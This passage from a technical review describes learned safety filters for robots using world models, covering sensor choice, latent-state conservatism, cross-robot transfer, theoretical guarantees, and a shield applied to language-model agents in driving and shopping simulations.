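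Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and thermal images. With no thermal camera on the robot, its shield policy lifted the pan in all 20 runs. They estimated that the colour images still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for thermal images. The model had probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, which would explain why the shield made the right movement. However, it often acted earlier than necessary.

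In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images showed a spill once it happened but gave little warning. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened once in 50 runs.

Kim and colleagues calibrated both filters to let through about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter then had to override at a predicted spill probability of 2%, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the filter with touch, with each letting 7 of 50 full bottles spill. But the camera-only filter blocked most of the harmless actions, allowing the pouring motion for only 18% of the empty bottles, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

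A world model's encoder can also discard obstacles that the camera shows, because it learns to make the next latent state predictable and can do this without representing every obstacle. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a simulated maze. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

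They compared three sources for the latent state, each with a filter calibrated to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions:

| Source of the latent state | Safe actions refused | Accepted share of dangers due to the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

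The first filter met its overall limit of 2% but accepted 15.3% of the dangers from the block, because most dangers in the data came from the walls. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

Mootz and colleagues also prove how many safe actions a simple filter must reject when the latent state is poor. Suppose the filter makes one decision for each group of similar latent states and actions. If a group contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, the filter must reject all ten to block the dangerous one. In the maze, 96% to 97% of the safe actions shared a group with a dangerous action when the latent state came from the world model, and 44% to 46% did when it came from the separate encoder. The exact shares depend on the size of the groups, and a trained classifier can do better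 by distinguishing actions within a group. The evidence comes from a single maze and a single world model.

### Moving the filter to another robot

A filter may also have to work on a robot it was not trained on. The same gripper movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle and another's past it. CrossSafe (Tabbara and colleagues, September 2026) therefore represents each arm segment by its position, orientation and velocity, and its shield policy outputs a change for each joint. A pretrained network supplies a description of the scene. For the margin, CrossSafe uses the simulator's distance between simplified shapes of the robot and the obstacle instead of a learned classifier.

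In simulation, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots used in training and to 49.8% on robots left out. The results for the left-out robots varied widely:

| Robot left out of training | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 44.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 60.4% |
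| Piper | 51.6% | 56.0% |

The Franka-Panda has seven joints per arm and the others have six, so the shield policy had to control a joint that none of its training robots had. On the Piper, the filter made collisions more frequent. Training on four robots instead of one lowered the average collision rate on unfamiliar robots only from 54.4% to 49.8%.

The discount factor and the computation time would both need to change for a real robot. The critic used γ = 0.9 at 25 steps per second, so it gave little weight to anything more than about 0.4 seconds ahead, which may explain some of the remaining collisions. Each decision also took 73 ms, which is longer than the 40 ms control step, and a moving arm can't wait for the result as a simulator can.

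### From the learned model to the real system

Even an exact solution for V in step 4 would hold only for the world model. To extend its guarantee to the real system, the shield needs two extra margins, which Mootz and colleagues describe in their summary of earlier proofs. One covers the world model's prediction error, and the other covers the largest difference in safety between real states that share a latent state.

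Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most 0.05, V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between latent states, and real states with the same latent state differ in safety by at most 0.3. The shield then needs a predicted value of at least 2 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.4 to be sure that the next real state is safe. For the opaque bottle, the second margin (0.3 in this example) would have to cover the whole difference between a spill and no spill, so the shield could never allow the bottle to tilt. Computing these margins also requires the true state and a safety formula, which these tasks lack.

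Statistical guarantees need less information. Mootz and colleagues prove that a calibrated filter accepts a dangerous action with probability at most δ, regardless of the quality of its latent state. If the backup policy reliably works from every state that counts as recoverable, the probability of leaving these states in one step is also at most δ. Like the conformal bounds in the previous section, this bound covers a single step and requires the dangerous actions in operation to resemble those used for calibration. In the maze, the filter was calibrated on random actions but then applied to a planner's actions.

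### Filtering the actions of language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to AI agents that act by writing text. The state is a text description of the situation, the action is the agent's output, and the margin comes from the simulated consequences, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate the safety value and to supply a safer action when the value is too low. When the model steered a simulated car by itself, it failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training on the task, and 13.2% for a policy with direct access to the car's state. In a shopping test, it kept the cart under a $50 budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. As a shield that advised a simulated driver, it reduced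 failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, but the reduction was smaller, from 67.8% to 57.1%, for a driver who responded only to urgent advice. In both advice tests, Pandya and colleagues gave the model the correct steering action, so it only had to decide when to speak and how to phrase the warning. Its safety estimates were also too optimistic in the driving task, where it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail. Training requires a simulator that reliably reports the consequences of actions, and many tasks given to such agents have none.
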